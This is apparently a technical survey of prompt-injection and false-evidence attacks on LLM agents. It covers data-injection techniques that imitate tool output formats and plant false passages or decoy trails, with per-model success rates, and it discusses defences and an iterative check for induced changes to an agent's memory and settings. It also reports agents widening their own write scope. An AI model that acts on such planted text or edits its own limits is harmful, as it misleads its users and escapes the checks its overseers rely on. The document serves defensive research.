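It also matters for provenance labels. The label "Body written by an outside sender" is correct for the planted email, however persuasive the email is. A compromised tool server could return the attacker's text as if it came from the company's accounts, and a label that relied on that server would then be wrong. Any correspondent can plant text, but falsifying a report usually requires control of a tool or of the connection to it. Most designs include both the tool and the connection in the trusted computing base.

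### Precedents in reinforcement learning

Both kinds of attack have close precedents in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) worked out the theory for false reports in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. When the true state is s, the agent sees ν(s) and acts on that, but its action takes effect in s. In their illustration, a car plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS reading and drives into a wall. They called this model a state-adversarial Markov decision process. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WMAttack*, still use the same kind of attacker against agents that plan with a learned model of their environment.

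The false observation has to come from a set B(s) of permitted alternatives, such as positions within the GPS's margin of error. The problem can become trivial if the attacker may show the agent anything at all. Even with such a limit, the theory has some odd results. In one example with three states, an attacker who mixes up the observations reduces the normally best policy to a reward of zero, while a policy of acting at random still earns something because it ignores what it sees. (An assistant that never reads its email is also immune to hostile emails.) Zhang, Chen and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage:

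greatest loss of reward ≤ 2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R × D

R is the size of the largest single reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. D is the most that any permitted false observation can change the agent's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. If false observations don't change what the agent does, D and the loss are both zero.

The limit is loose, however. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front of D is 19,802, although the total discounted reward can't exceed 100. The limit is therefore useful only if D is below about half of one percent. For agents that read text, there is also no obvious way to define the set B(s) for an email. Requiring a payload to keep its field's type still allows any text in the body.

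In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) objected that real attackers can't usually edit what another agent sees. A pedestrian can step into view of a self-driving car's camera but can't make a building disappear. A trader can send orders that show up in a rival program's data feed but can't alter anyone else's orders. They therefore limited their attacker to acting in a world it shared with the victim.

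The experiments used simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time. The attacker's blocker, which had trained against the runner while the runner's program stayed fixed, won 86% without standing up. It lay on the ground in positions that made the runner's program choose bad movements. To check that physical obstruction wasn't the cause, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, which then won 99% of its games against the same attacker.

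The attack was less reliable under tighter constraints. In simulated sumo, where falling over loses the match, one victim fell in 88% of its bouts, but the attacker did worse than ordinary opponents against the other two victims. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a setting designed to isolate the effect of observation. A road separates the simulated human from the robot and neither may cross it, so the human can affect the robot only through what the robot observes.

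Current threat models for language agents combine the two ideas. The attacker edits an observation, as in the GPS example, by replacing f with p, written õₜ = oₜ[f ← p]. The credible-control requirement limits the attacker to edits they could credibly make, just as the trader can write only their own orders.

### The permission bound

A useful limit on damage for language agents has to come from outside the model. Suppose that a check in the surrounding system decides which of the agent's proposed actions run. Let Σ be the set of all sequences of actions that the check would let through in a given period, such as a day. Then, for every payload p,

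harm caused by p ≤ the greatest harm that any sequence in Σ could do

In the worst case, the payload makes the model output whatever the attacker wants at every step. Those outputs are still only proposals. If the check allows only sequences in Σ, the sequence that runs can do no more harm than the worst sequence in Σ. This limit doesn't depend on the payload's wording or on the attacker's knowledge or persistence. An attacker who can rewrite every tool result faces the same limit as one who can add a comment, though the stronger attacker is more likely to get close to it.

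This argument assumes nothing about the model but several things about the rest of the system. The check must be a reference monitor in Anderson's sense, so that every action with an effect passes through it and neither the attacker nor the agent can change its rules or the data it consults. It must also apply those rules correctly, and each tool must do only what its permission describes.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, list much the same trusted parts: the monitor, its policy, the tools, the tracking of untrusted data and the channel for human approval. They also show that these parts may not work correctly. A simple check on tool-call arguments admitted 18 of 33 attack variants that would have had an unauthorised effect, and their strictest check admitted one.

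The bound can also be uncomfortably high. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) studies services that store data for many separate customers, or tenants, such as hotels. Like the derivation above, it assumes that the attacker fully controls the agent's behaviour. If a manager's login covers a group of hotels, one successful injection can reach the data of every hotel in the group, even if the manager asked about only one. In 41 trials, agents were given a plausible pretext for reading another tenant's records, and in 26 they tried to do so. In all 26, the service checked the login, found that it covered the other tenant, and returned the records.

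Here, as with Hardy's compiler, the check works, but the harm comes from actions the permissions allow. Aljumaily and colleagues found the same problem when they simulated a model that always obeys the attacker. Their strictest monitor blocked every severe action, yet the attacker still caused some unauthorised effect in 23.1% of episodes. These effects came from misuse of permitted actions, such as putting a false statement in a report the agent was allowed to write or a phishing link in an email it was allowed to send.

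The bound fails if the agent can rewrite its own limits. Baig and colleagues removed the tenant's name from the tool but left the scope setting writable, and the bound failed this way in 12 of 56 trials.

### An invoice agent with a daily limit

A hypothetical agent pays bills for a small company. Each morning, the owner asks it to pay the invoices that are due. It can read the inbox and the company's ledger, request payments and write the owner a short report. A payment service outside the model rejects any payment above $5,000 and any payment after the third in a day. The attacker writes the body of one email.

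| Part | Can the attacker change it? | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Body of one email | Yes, directly | Anyone can write to the company |
| Owner's request, system prompt, model, tools | No | The attacker is observation-only |
| Ledger and other people's emails | Not directly | The attacker writes one component |
| Number, payee, amount and timing of payment requests | Through the agent | The model may act on what it reads |
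| The report to the owner | Through the agent | The model may repeat what it reads |
| The $5,000 and three-payment limits | No | The service stores them, and no tool of the agent's can change them |

The worst daily loss follows in four steps:

1. The email leads the agent to request any number of payments, of any size, to the attacker. This is the worst case and assumes nothing about the model's resistance.
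2. Money leaves the account only through the payment service. This assumes that the agent has no other way to pay, such as a stored card number.
3. Each payment is at most $5,000. This assumes that the service applies its limit correctly and that the limit stays as the owner set it.
4. At most three payments go through. This assumes that the service keeps the count itself, across all of the agent's sessions, so that restarting the agent doesn't reset it.

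The company can therefore lose at most 3 × $5,000 = $15,000 in a day. If the agent has already paid one genuine invoice that morning, the attacker can take at most $10,000.

The attacker can reach this figure without making the agent do anything unusual. *CounterSteer* separates "tool hijack", in which the agent calls a tool the attacker chose, from "parameter manipulation", in which the agent calls the right tool with a value the attacker chose. Here the agent was already going to use the payment tool, so the attacker only needs to change the account number.

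The owner's instruction also affects whether such a payment counts as an attack. Under the definition in *AttriGuard*, the payment is not an attack if the owner authorised that particular email to determine it completely. An owner who says "Pay the invoices that are due" gives less authority than that, because the agent may use emails for facts about what the company owes but may not let a stranger's email determine who gets the money.

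The $15,000 limit applies per day, not per attack. If the email stays in the inbox and the agent reads it every morning, the loss could reach $75,000 over five days unless somebody notices. A count that resets at midnight would allow three payments just before and three just after, or $30,000 within a few minutes. A rolling 24-hour count would prevent this. A list of approved payees would reduce the amount a stranger could steal, as long as the agent couldn't add names to it.

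The figure also doesn't cover harm that people do after reading what the agent writes. *Kairos* explicitly excludes harm from the agent's response text alone, and the payment limits don't cover it either. The email might cause the agent to report that a supplier has new bank details and that a $40,000 invoice is too large for it to pay. The owner could then send the $40,000 personally, and the payment service would have no reason to stop a transfer that the agent never requested.

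## Can false evidence mislead an agent without giving it an instruction?

The email that leads the invoice agent to report new bank details only has to state something false that the agent then repeats. It doesn't need to include an instruction. Most research on indirect prompt injection concerns instruction injection, in which the model treats retrieved data as a command, and many defences look for text that reads like a command. Several studies from 2026 also tested false evidence and found that agents often act on it, even in a setting where injected commands almost never worked.

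### Attacker text that passes for trusted data

In an ordinary mail program, typing someone else's name in the body of an email doesn't change the sender's address at the top, but a language model can confuse the two. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe an attack in which the model treats an attacker's text as data from a trusted tool. Their attacker is observation-only, and the agent, its tools and the services behind them all work correctly. The attacker must know the format in which the agent receives its data, but anyone who can run the agent or read its source code can usually learn that.

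The team divides the data in an agent's context into two parts, D = (D_T, D_U). The trusted part, D_T, is what a tool or the agent generates by its own logic, such as a web page's address or the name of the tool that ran. The untrusted part, D_U, comes from outside with little or no change, so an attacker can control it. A single email contains both. The mail service supplies the sender's address, the message identifier and the field labels, so these belong to D_T. The subject line and body belong to D_U because the sender chose them.

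Let I be the instructions in the context, D_A the attacker's text, and LLM(I, D) the model's output. The sign ‖ means that the second text sits inside the first. When instruction injection succeeds,

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

The left side is the real situation, with the attacker's text inside the untrusted data. The right side is an imaginary one in which the same text is part of the instructions. The attack has worked if the model's output is almost the same in both. For agent data injection, the formula is

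LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

An attacker who controls only external text needs no extra access if the agent mistakes that text for trusted data. The agent's instructions remain intact, so it continues the user's task but uses the attacker's data. For example, a programmer might tell a coding agent to apply only fixes that the project's maintainer recommends. If the agent mistakes a stranger's comment for the maintainer's, it can follow that instruction exactly and still run the stranger's code.

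This mistake is possible because a model reads structure less strictly than an ordinary program does. Tools often return records in JSON, a format that uses punctuation to show where each field begins and ends. A parser, the program that reads JSON, follows exact rules, so a tool can mark punctuation inside a comment as ordinary text and the parser will never take it for the end of the comment. A model instead infers from the whole text where one record probably ends and the next begins, and a rough imitation of the punctuation may be enough to mislead it. Choi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with several imitations that a parser would not accept as structure, and between 35.8% and 43.3% of the attacks on JSON still worked.

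They tested six models outside any agent, on 157 cases that imitated the output of email, calendar, code-hosting and similar tools. In each case, the model had to answer a simple factual question, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events there were. An attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's false answer.

| Model | Attack success on JSON | Attack success on web page data |
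|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Web agents generally don't neutralise structural markers in a page's text, so the test let the attacker use genuine markers in web pages but only imitations in JSON. The two columns therefore don't show that web pages are inherently harder to read.

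Choi and colleagues also found the weakness in real products. The browsing agents Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser mistook text written by a site's users for the identifiers that tell the agent what it is clicking on. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI mistook text in a comment for the record of who wrote it, and text in the description of a proposed code change for the record of which tools the agent had already run. The coding agents ask the user to approve commands by default, but they explained each command based on their mistaken reading, so a user had little reason to refuse. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports. The attack failed against another browsing agent, ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers that an outsider can't easily predict.

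### Defences that look for commands

To test whole agents, the same team used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in email, banking, travel and office software. They ran its 935 existing instruction injections and 108 new data injections against an agent built on GPT-5.2. With no added defence, 0.2% of the instruction injections succeeded, compared with 49.1% of the data injections. Across the defences they tried, the success rate stayed between 0.0% and 0.7% for instruction injections but reached 50.0% for data injections.

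The rate of instruction injection was already 0.2% without the added defences, so they don't explain why it is low. Choi and colleagues attribute the low rate to the model's training. The comparison is also between attacks from a 2024 benchmark and attacks the team had just written, so some of the gap may reflect how familiar the older attacks have become.

Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that screens text for injected instructions, caught 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections. AlignmentCheck uses a model to judge whether the agent's actions still fit the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 data injections, which is understandable because the actions usually did fit the request. It flagged the other 14 for human review, but identified the planted data as the cause in only one of them.

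Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy, reduced the attack success rate to 22.2%. Adding a secret random string to the name of each genuine field reduced it to 28.7%, and the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell only from 86.5% to 83.3%. The attacks that still worked mostly added a false entry to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra transaction in a list it was totaling. The agent included the entry even though its field names lacked the secret string.

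Another possible defense is to remove suspicious punctuation from untrusted text, but web addresses and file paths need that punctuation too. In the tests of models alone, this cut the success rate of attacks on JSON to 3.0% or less, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from over 81% to around 70%. CaMeL fixes the agent's plan in advance and tracks the origin of each value. Its strictest version was the only defense that stopped all 108 attacks, but it completed just 36.5% of harmless tasks.

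### False passages that agents believe

An attacker can sometimes mislead an agent with plainly worded falsehoods. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied agents that accepted such falsehoods in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*. Their program sat between each agent and its tools and could rewrite whatever the tools returned, which gives an attacker more control than writing a single web page does. In their first set of experiments, though, the program only added false passages to the search results, which an outsider might also achieve by publishing enough false pages.

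The agents had to judge claims from a fact-checking dataset using ten retrieved passages, of which one, three or five were false. The researchers measured the share of verdicts that were wrong, excluding cases in which the agent said it couldn't tell.

| Agent | No attack | 10% of passages false | 30% false | 50% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 37.3% | 54.7% | 58.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0% | 29.3% | 43.3% | 36.2% |
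| Llama-3-70B | 5.4% | 33.3% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.8% | 71.1% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7% | 34.7% | 50.7% | 66.2% |
| All five | 7.9% | 40.2% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

A single false passage in ten raised the overall error rate from 7.9% to 40.2%. Going from three false passages to five made little further difference. An attacker therefore doesn't have to dominate the search results. (Qwen2.5's figures come from fewer runs than the others because the service that hosted it often returned errors.)

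The style of the false passages also mattered. Text in the neutral tone of a news agency misled the agents in 54.8% of cases, compared with 42.4% for formal prose full of citations and 36.9% for rumours. Zhan and colleagues suggest that training has made models less likely to accept text that is obviously meant to persuade. A filter that looks for suspicious wording would find the least of it in the most effective passages.

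They also report that agents wrongly rejected true claims 14.5% of the time when the wording was hedged, as in "results suggest", and 6.8% of the time when the same claims sounded certain. An attacker could in principle discredit a true statement by rewording it more cautiously. The evidence is thin, however. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no difference on true claims, and Qwen2.5 rejected hedged ones less often, so the effect came from the other two agents. Their percentages also look like fractions of about 15 claims, in which case a difference of 20 points is three claims.

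All five models date from 2024. Zhan and colleagues later repeated part of the study on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, with 100 scenarios for each. When half of the passages were false, the newer models still gave wrong verdicts 42.5% of the time on average, down from about 58% for the older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best at 26.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 worst at 52.4%. The repeat covered only this condition, so it doesn't show whether one false passage in ten would still mislead the newer models as much.

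The task was also hard because the agents had no independent way to check the tools' output. A careful person judging an unfamiliar claim from ten passages, five of them false, might not do well either.

### False trails that waste effort

False evidence can also do harm when the agent never states anything false. In their second set of experiments, Zhan and colleagues gave agents a network of 9,878 real academic papers and their references, then added fake papers that cited one another in a loop. An agent that followed these references could end up back where it started. Each agent could make only ten tool calls per task, so opening fake papers left fewer calls for real ones.

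The agents opened at least one fake paper in 59.1% of runs. The rates were 96.1% for Qwen2.5, 94.6% for GPT-4o, 74.7% for DeepSeek-V3 and 25.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama-3 had the lowest rate, 5.6%, but it hardly used its tools. It both retrieved a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of its 450 runs, and it opened a fake paper in 7 of those 8. Zhan and colleagues therefore treat Llama-3 as untested rather than robust, since an agent that avoids fake papers by never following references can't do its task. When they count only the runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet properly used the tools, its rate doubles to 50.9%.

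The agents could recognise crude fakes to some extent. They entered traps built from convincing papers in 55.4% of runs, compared with 26.4% for traps with obvious anomalies.

The paper describes these traps as causing "infinite loops", which overstates what usually happened. Agents that entered a trap made an average of 3.8 retrieval calls, of which 2.0 went to fake papers, and they returned to the first fake paper only 0.54 times per run. Most wasted a couple of steps and then stopped or moved on. That would still matter in a long research task with many traps, but the experiments didn't test such a task.

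The newer models seem no better at avoiding a false trail, but they leave it sooner. They entered the traps in 72.7% of runs, the same as the average for the four older agents that used their tools. Once inside, they spent 35.9% of their steps on fake papers, compared with about 55% for the older agents.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false content and avoiding false trails are separate abilities, and that strength in one often comes with weakness in the other. Their figures give little support to the second claim. Among the four older agents that used their tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on both tests and Qwen2.5 did worst on both. In the newer group, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 ranked in the top two on both. The evidence for separate abilities is somewhat better, because a statistical model trained to predict the success of one attack scored 0.55 and 0.58 when applied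 to the other, where 0.5 is chance. Still, ten agents are too few to settle how the two abilities are related.

Wasted effort was also the most consistent result in *AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026), which planted false evidence in capture-the-flag exercises. In these security exercises, an agent has to break into a deliberately vulnerable web application and recover a secret string, the flag. The team built 11 new challenges and ran them with and without a trap, such as a fake flag, a decoy page or a message that falsely confirmed a result. The weakness, the route to the flag and the flag checker stayed the same, so any change in the agent's behaviour should come from the trap.

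Without traps, six models recovered 41% of the flags. The researchers then tested 14 traps on the three strongest self-hosted models, and a smaller selection on GPT-5, using challenges that the models could usually solve. Agents that still recovered the flag typically used about 20 more turns and 2,000 more reasoning tokens. The effect on success varied much more. Gemma-4 31B lost almost no flags, while GPT-OSS 120B lost between half and two-thirds of them to the most damaging traps.

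Those losses can't all be attributed to false evidence, however, because some of the traps give an instruction, and Golinelli and colleagues don't report those separately. The most damaging traps, which pointed the agent towards a decoy, are also the most like instructions. A page that falsely presented a result as valid comes closer to pure evidence. With that page, Gemma-4 still solved an easy database challenge in all five trials, but it took 39 more turns than its usual 10 or so. On a different challenge, DeepSeek-V4 Flash's successes fell from five out of five to two out of five. These individual results are rough, because each condition had only five trials and the study didn't test the effect of harmless extra text.

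In the study, DeepSeek-V4 followed a decoy in 57% of its runs and solved 87% of those, about the same as when it ignored the decoys. GPT-OSS followed decoys less often, in 47% of runs, but its success rate was 28% when it did and 65% when it didn't. It spent a median of about 14 steps on decoy pages, compared with about 4 for the other models, so its problem seems to be less that it is fooled than that it doesn't give up on a false lead. The decoys may not explain the whole difference in its success rate, though, because agents may also be more likely to try one when a challenge is already going badly.

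### False claims inside a legitimate task

In real work, false evidence often comes from someone the agent has good reason to consult. The benchmark by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, which includes the refund dispute described earlier, tests this situation. They call the attack "task tampering" because it changes the result of the user's task instead of replacing the task.

One of its 90 cases concerns a used camera that cost $2,799.99. The camera was listed with a burst speed of 20 frames per second, but the buyer measured 8.2 and asked for a refund. The marketplace's policy gives weight to measurable evidence of a defect. The seller can add text only to its own evidence, and uses that text to present the buyer's measurements as subjective experience. If the agent accepts that description, it denies the refund. Denying refunds is a normal action for this agent, so the denial alone would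 not reveal the manipulation.

The benchmark keeps the harmful outcome of each case fixed and varies what the attacker's text misleads the agent about. In the refund dispute, a buyer who wants $1,074.99 instead of the authorised $899.99 could demand it, cite a non-existent rule that adds repair costs, or claim that the figure on the screen leaves those costs out. The researchers wrote 1,343 such attacks and ran them on five models: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2.5. They also tried several defences, including the filter from DRIFT, which uses a model to remove injected instructions from tool results.

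| What the text misleads the agent about | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, DRIFT's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcome to pursue | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| Which rule governs the decision | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| What an action will lead to | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Which actions are available | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| What an observed value means | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| What is currently true | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The first row is closest to ordinary instruction injection, and the filter handles it well. The filter does much worse on the last two rows, where the attacker's text looks like other evidence. In the runs the researchers examined in detail, it completely removed about 80% of the texts that demanded an outcome but only about 30% of those that misstated a fact or its meaning. An attacker can phrase a false interpretation as an order to read a number in a certain way, or make a demand without phrasing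 it as an order, so the rows don't divide neatly into instructions and statements.

Checking the agent's actions helped even less. Progent lowered the average attack success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%, and in the detailed runs it blocked 8 of 116 harmful tool calls. The attacks nearly always used a tool that the task required and changed only a value that the agent had to look up while it worked, such as an amount or a recipient. A policy written from the user's request can't contain the right value if the request doesn't. That probably explains why Progent did better in the tests by Choi and colleagues, where its policies sometimes did restrict the value that the attacker had corrupted. CaMeL again protected best, letting 1.3% of attacks succeed, but it completed only 13.3% of harmless tasks.

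The agents noticed some kinds of falsehood more often than others. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly resisted attacks that demanded an outcome, it identified the text as manipulation 69.2% of the time. Both models in this part of the study identified manipulation least often when the text misstated a fact or the meaning of an observation.

### Checking who may say what

Kariyappa and colleagues, whose attacker controls one component of an observation, propose PIPES as a defence against this kind of attack. It screens each tool result before the agent reads it, checking whether the text is the kind of information that belongs in that place, which they call a prior, and whether its source has the standing to make the claim. It doesn't check whether the text contains an instruction.

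The PIPES restaurant example shows why this approach might work better than a search for commands. If the attacker's tags order the agent to choose a restaurant rated 3.9, a check on the agent's actions can detect the attempt to take control and block the purchase. If the tags instead claim that the restaurant has a platform rating of 4.9, the agent mistakes it for the highest-rated restaurant, and the same check approves the purchase because the user asked for the highest-rated one. PIPES would remove the tag in either case, because a merchant's tags should describe the food and have no authority over the platform's ratings.

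The screening has several steps:

1. Ordinary code divides the tool result into units, such as the fields of a restaurant listing or the separate emails in an inbox.
2. In a structured record, the code checks numbers and other values with a fixed format and treats them as trusted reference data.
3. Each remaining text field comes with a short description of what it should contain and who controls it. For emails, web pages and files, which could contain almost anything, PIPES also uses the agent's earlier steps. If the agent opened the inbox to find a verification code from GitHub, then a code from GitHub is what it should expect.
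4. A language model reports any unit that goes beyond its expected content, or that contradicts a source with more authority.
5. In the experiments, PIPES then deleted the whole unit. An operator could choose to add a warning or ask a person instead.

In the tests of PIPES, the team's adaptive attacker had ten attempts at each case and could read both the agent's and the defence's reasoning. The table gives averages over six sets of tasks, weighted equally. PromptArmor uses a model to find and delete injected text, and the action check uses a model to review each tool call.

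| Defence | Gemma 4 31B: attacks | Gemma 4 31B: harmless tasks | GPT-5.6 Luna: attacks | GPT-5.6 Luna: harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 90.6% | 21.6% | 84.0% |
| Action check | 21.0% | 82.5% | 14.8% | 76.2% |
| PromptArmor | 33.7% | 91.2% | 10.7% | 83.6% |
| DRIFT (full) | 11.4% | 83.1% | 7.1% | 79.5% |
| PIPES | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1.1% | 86.5% |

PIPES stopped more attacks than the alternatives and didn't reduce the agents' performance on harmless tasks. These results are strong, especially because the attacker could see why each attempt had failed. But the attacker was itself Gemma 4 31B, and a more capable model might find wordings that it missed. Three of the six sets contained only 20 attacks each, so one successful attack in those sets changes the success rate by five percentage points. PIPES also relies on a language model for its central judgement, which puts that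 model in the trusted computing base.

Its first step may also help against agent data injection. Ordinary code separates the emails, so a forged email inside the body of a real one remains part of the real one, with the real sender's label. The experiments didn't separately measure whether the model that judges the units would respect that label.

### Evidence that the attacker can't write

PIPES checks whether a source is entitled to make a claim, but it can't determine whether the claim is true. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that a false value can pass if it fits expectations, comes from the expected source and doesn't contradict anything with more authority. A stranger posing as the company's supplier might fail the check because the mail system shows a different address. But a genuine supplier who bills for 120 boxes after delivering 100 would pass, because suppliers are expected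 to state quantities on their invoices.

As with the false bank details, the remedy is to check the claim against a record that the attacker doesn't control. Michael Schlichtkrull's *Attacks by Content* (2025), as summarised by Kariyappa and colleagues, proposes that agents compare a retrieved document with evidence that supports or refutes it, and consider which sources deserve trust. The task-tampering benchmark offers some support for this approach. In every case, the user's request either settles the disputed decision or names a record or procedure that does. When GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly resisted an attack, they cited that deciding request, record or procedure about 99% of the time.

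The overall rates are loosely consistent with this. When undefended agents had a designated authority available, 17.0% of attacks succeeded. Zhan and colleagues tested agents without one, and even the newer agents gave wrong verdicts 42.5% of the time when half of their passages were false. The two studies used different tasks, attacks and mostly different models, so having an authority can't explain the whole gap.

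Five web pages that repeat the same false claim don't confirm it if one attacker wrote them all, and Zhan and colleagues found that extra false passages tended to increase errors. The flag checker in *AgentLSD* is a better model of an independent source. It holds the correct answer, which nothing planted in the application can change, and an agent can check whether a flag is real by submitting it. A fake flag could therefore never count as a solution, though agents still lost time on it. For the invoice agent, the nearest equivalent is a delivery record kept by the company's own warehouse. If the record shows that 100 boxes arrived, the agent can question an invoice for 120, as long as it has access to the record and has been told to check it.

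## Can such an attacker end up changing the parts declared out of reach?

The invoice agent can rely on a warehouse's delivery record to check invoices only if the agent can't edit that record. Suppose the company lets the agent correct typing errors in delivery records. The supplier who billed for 120 boxes still can't edit the record, but an email claiming that the warehouse miscounted could lead the agent to change the recorded count from 100 to 120, which would make it match the invoice.

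A threat model stating that the attacker cannot edit the delivery record would be correct here, and the company would still lose money. The statement rules out direct changes by the attacker but not induced changes, which the agent makes because of what it read. Induced changes matter most in components that shape the agent's later behaviour, such as its memory, settings and list of tools, because a changed settings file can affect every task that follows, while a false delivery figure affects one invoice.

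### How outside text gets into an agent's own files

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, consider an attacker who cannot touch the memory database, the system prompt, or the tools and their descriptions. They list three ways in which such an attacker's text can still end up in memory:

- The agent may have a tool for saving the user's preferences and may mistake the attacker's text for one.
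- The system may summarise each session, including the tool results, and store the summary.
- A retrieval system may keep earlier results or usage patterns and reuse them.

With automatic summaries, the agent never has to decide to save anything. The hostile text only has to survive the summary.

Storing an agent's memory where an attacker can't edit it doesn't fully protect it. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight coding agents and considered several kinds of attacker, including one who can edit files in the workspace. Two of the agents kept their memory outside the workspace, so this attacker couldn't change it directly. But an agent that writes its own notes can still save a misleading one after reading a hostile page.

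All eight agents kept their rule files, which contain standing instructions, inside the workspace. An agent that may edit anything in its workspace can therefore edit some of its own instructions, unless the product makes an exception for those files.

### A check that repeats until nothing changes

A developer can find these routes on paper, before anyone attacks the system:

1. List the components. For each one, note which people and programs can write it and which programs read it.
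2. Mark every component that the attacker can write directly.
3. Find every program that reads a marked component, starting with the agent, and mark everything that program can write.
4. If a marked component controls what a program may write, assume that the attacker has chosen the most permissive setting.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a pass adds no new marks.

In symbols, let W₀ be the set of components the attacker can write directly, and let P(W) be everything that some program could write after reading, or being configured by, something in W. Each pass computes

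Wₙ₊₁ = Wₙ ∪ P(Wₙ)

and the check ends when Wₙ₊₁ = Wₙ. It must end, because there are only so many components to mark.

More than one pass is needed because a changed setting can widen the agent's access, and because other programs may read the files the agent has changed. Without these two effects, a single pass would find everything.

Like the permission bound, the check assumes the worst about the model. A mark means that the component's safety depends on the model ignoring the hostile text. The model may well ignore it, so an attack on a marked component won't necessarily succeed.

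### A six-component example

A hypothetical coding agent reads comments on a project's issues, which strangers can post. It can write to the project's files and to its own memory. A settings file lists the folders the agent may write to, and a command checker compares every tool call with those settings. The tool list and the command checker are in a folder that the settings normally exclude.

In one version of the product, the settings file is in the project folder, so the agent can write to it. In the other, the file belongs to an administrator's account that the agent can't use. The table shows the pass in which each component is marked.

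| Component | Contents | Agent can write the settings file | Agent can't write the settings file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue comments | Text from strangers | Start | Start |
| Project files | Code and documentation | Pass 1 | Pass 1 |
| Memory | The agent's notes for later sessions | Pass 1 | Pass 1 |
| Settings file | Folders the agent may write to | Pass 1 | Never |
| Tool list | Names, descriptions and addresses of tools | Pass 2 | Never |
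| Command checker | The program that enforces the settings | Pass 2 | Never |

If the agent can write the settings file, a comment can lead it to add the excluded folder to the settings. The next pass then marks the tool list and the command checker, and all six components depend on the model's behaviour. If the agent can't write that file, the second pass adds nothing, and only three components are marked. In both versions, the attacker has direct access to only one comment box.

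The smaller result also assumes that no other program reads the project files and acts on them, which is often false on a programmer's own machine. A sandbox restricts what a program can reach, but Fadilpašić (2026), in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*, raises the case of a component outside the sandbox that reads the agent's output. According to @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, the security firm Pillar Security found this pattern in four coding agents. The same article covers a warning from Docker, which sells sandboxes for coding agents. Docker's sandboxes share a store of skills by default, so a skill that one agent changes becomes input for the next agent that loads it. Docker therefore treats all sandboxes that share a store as one trust boundary. The check would mark the store in one pass and the second agent's files in the next.

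The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the system. If one file holds both the editor's window colour and the list of permitted folders, the agent may need to write to it for a harmless reason. Splitting the file in two would let the agent change the colour but not the permissions.

### Biba's integrity rule

The check looks for violations of a rule that K. J. Biba set out in *Integrity considerations for secure computer systems*, a 1977 report for the MITRE Corporation. Designers of agent memory still cite the report, for example in *SAFE-Mem* (2026). Biba was concerned with improper modification. *SPA* (2026) gives a version of the rule for agents, in which low-integrity data should not influence actions that require higher-integrity inputs.

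*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) divides this into a rule for reading and a rule for writing. A program that reads data below its own level drops to the level of that data, and no program may write to anything above its level. If L(x) is the level of x, then after program p reads data d,

L(p) becomes the lower of L(p) and L(d)

and p may write to component c only if L(c) ≤ L(p).

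These rules are enough to keep the check's marks from spreading upwards. Suppose there are two levels, high and low, and everything the attacker can write directly is low. Any program that reads a low component becomes low, and a low program can write only to low components. Every pass of the check can therefore mark only low components. A settings file labelled high is never marked, provided that something outside the model maintains the labels and enforces the rules.

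A hostile comment can prompt an agent to open up a folder in its settings without the agent copying any of the comment's text. A system that only tracked copied text would miss that change. Biba's rule blocks it by lowering the level of the whole agent once it has read the comment. This may seem crude, since most of what the agent writes will have nothing to do with the hostile text.

Useful work also ends up with a low level, including any fix for issue 212 that the agent writes after reading the comments. Someone therefore has to be able to raise the level of the result, for example by reviewing it. In *ClawMMU* (2026), a design for agent memory, a note that the agent derives from several sources gets the lowest authority among them, and only the owner can raise it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) instead requires confirmation from at least two independent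 parties, such as separate authenticated channels, so that one attacker can't supply both confirmations.

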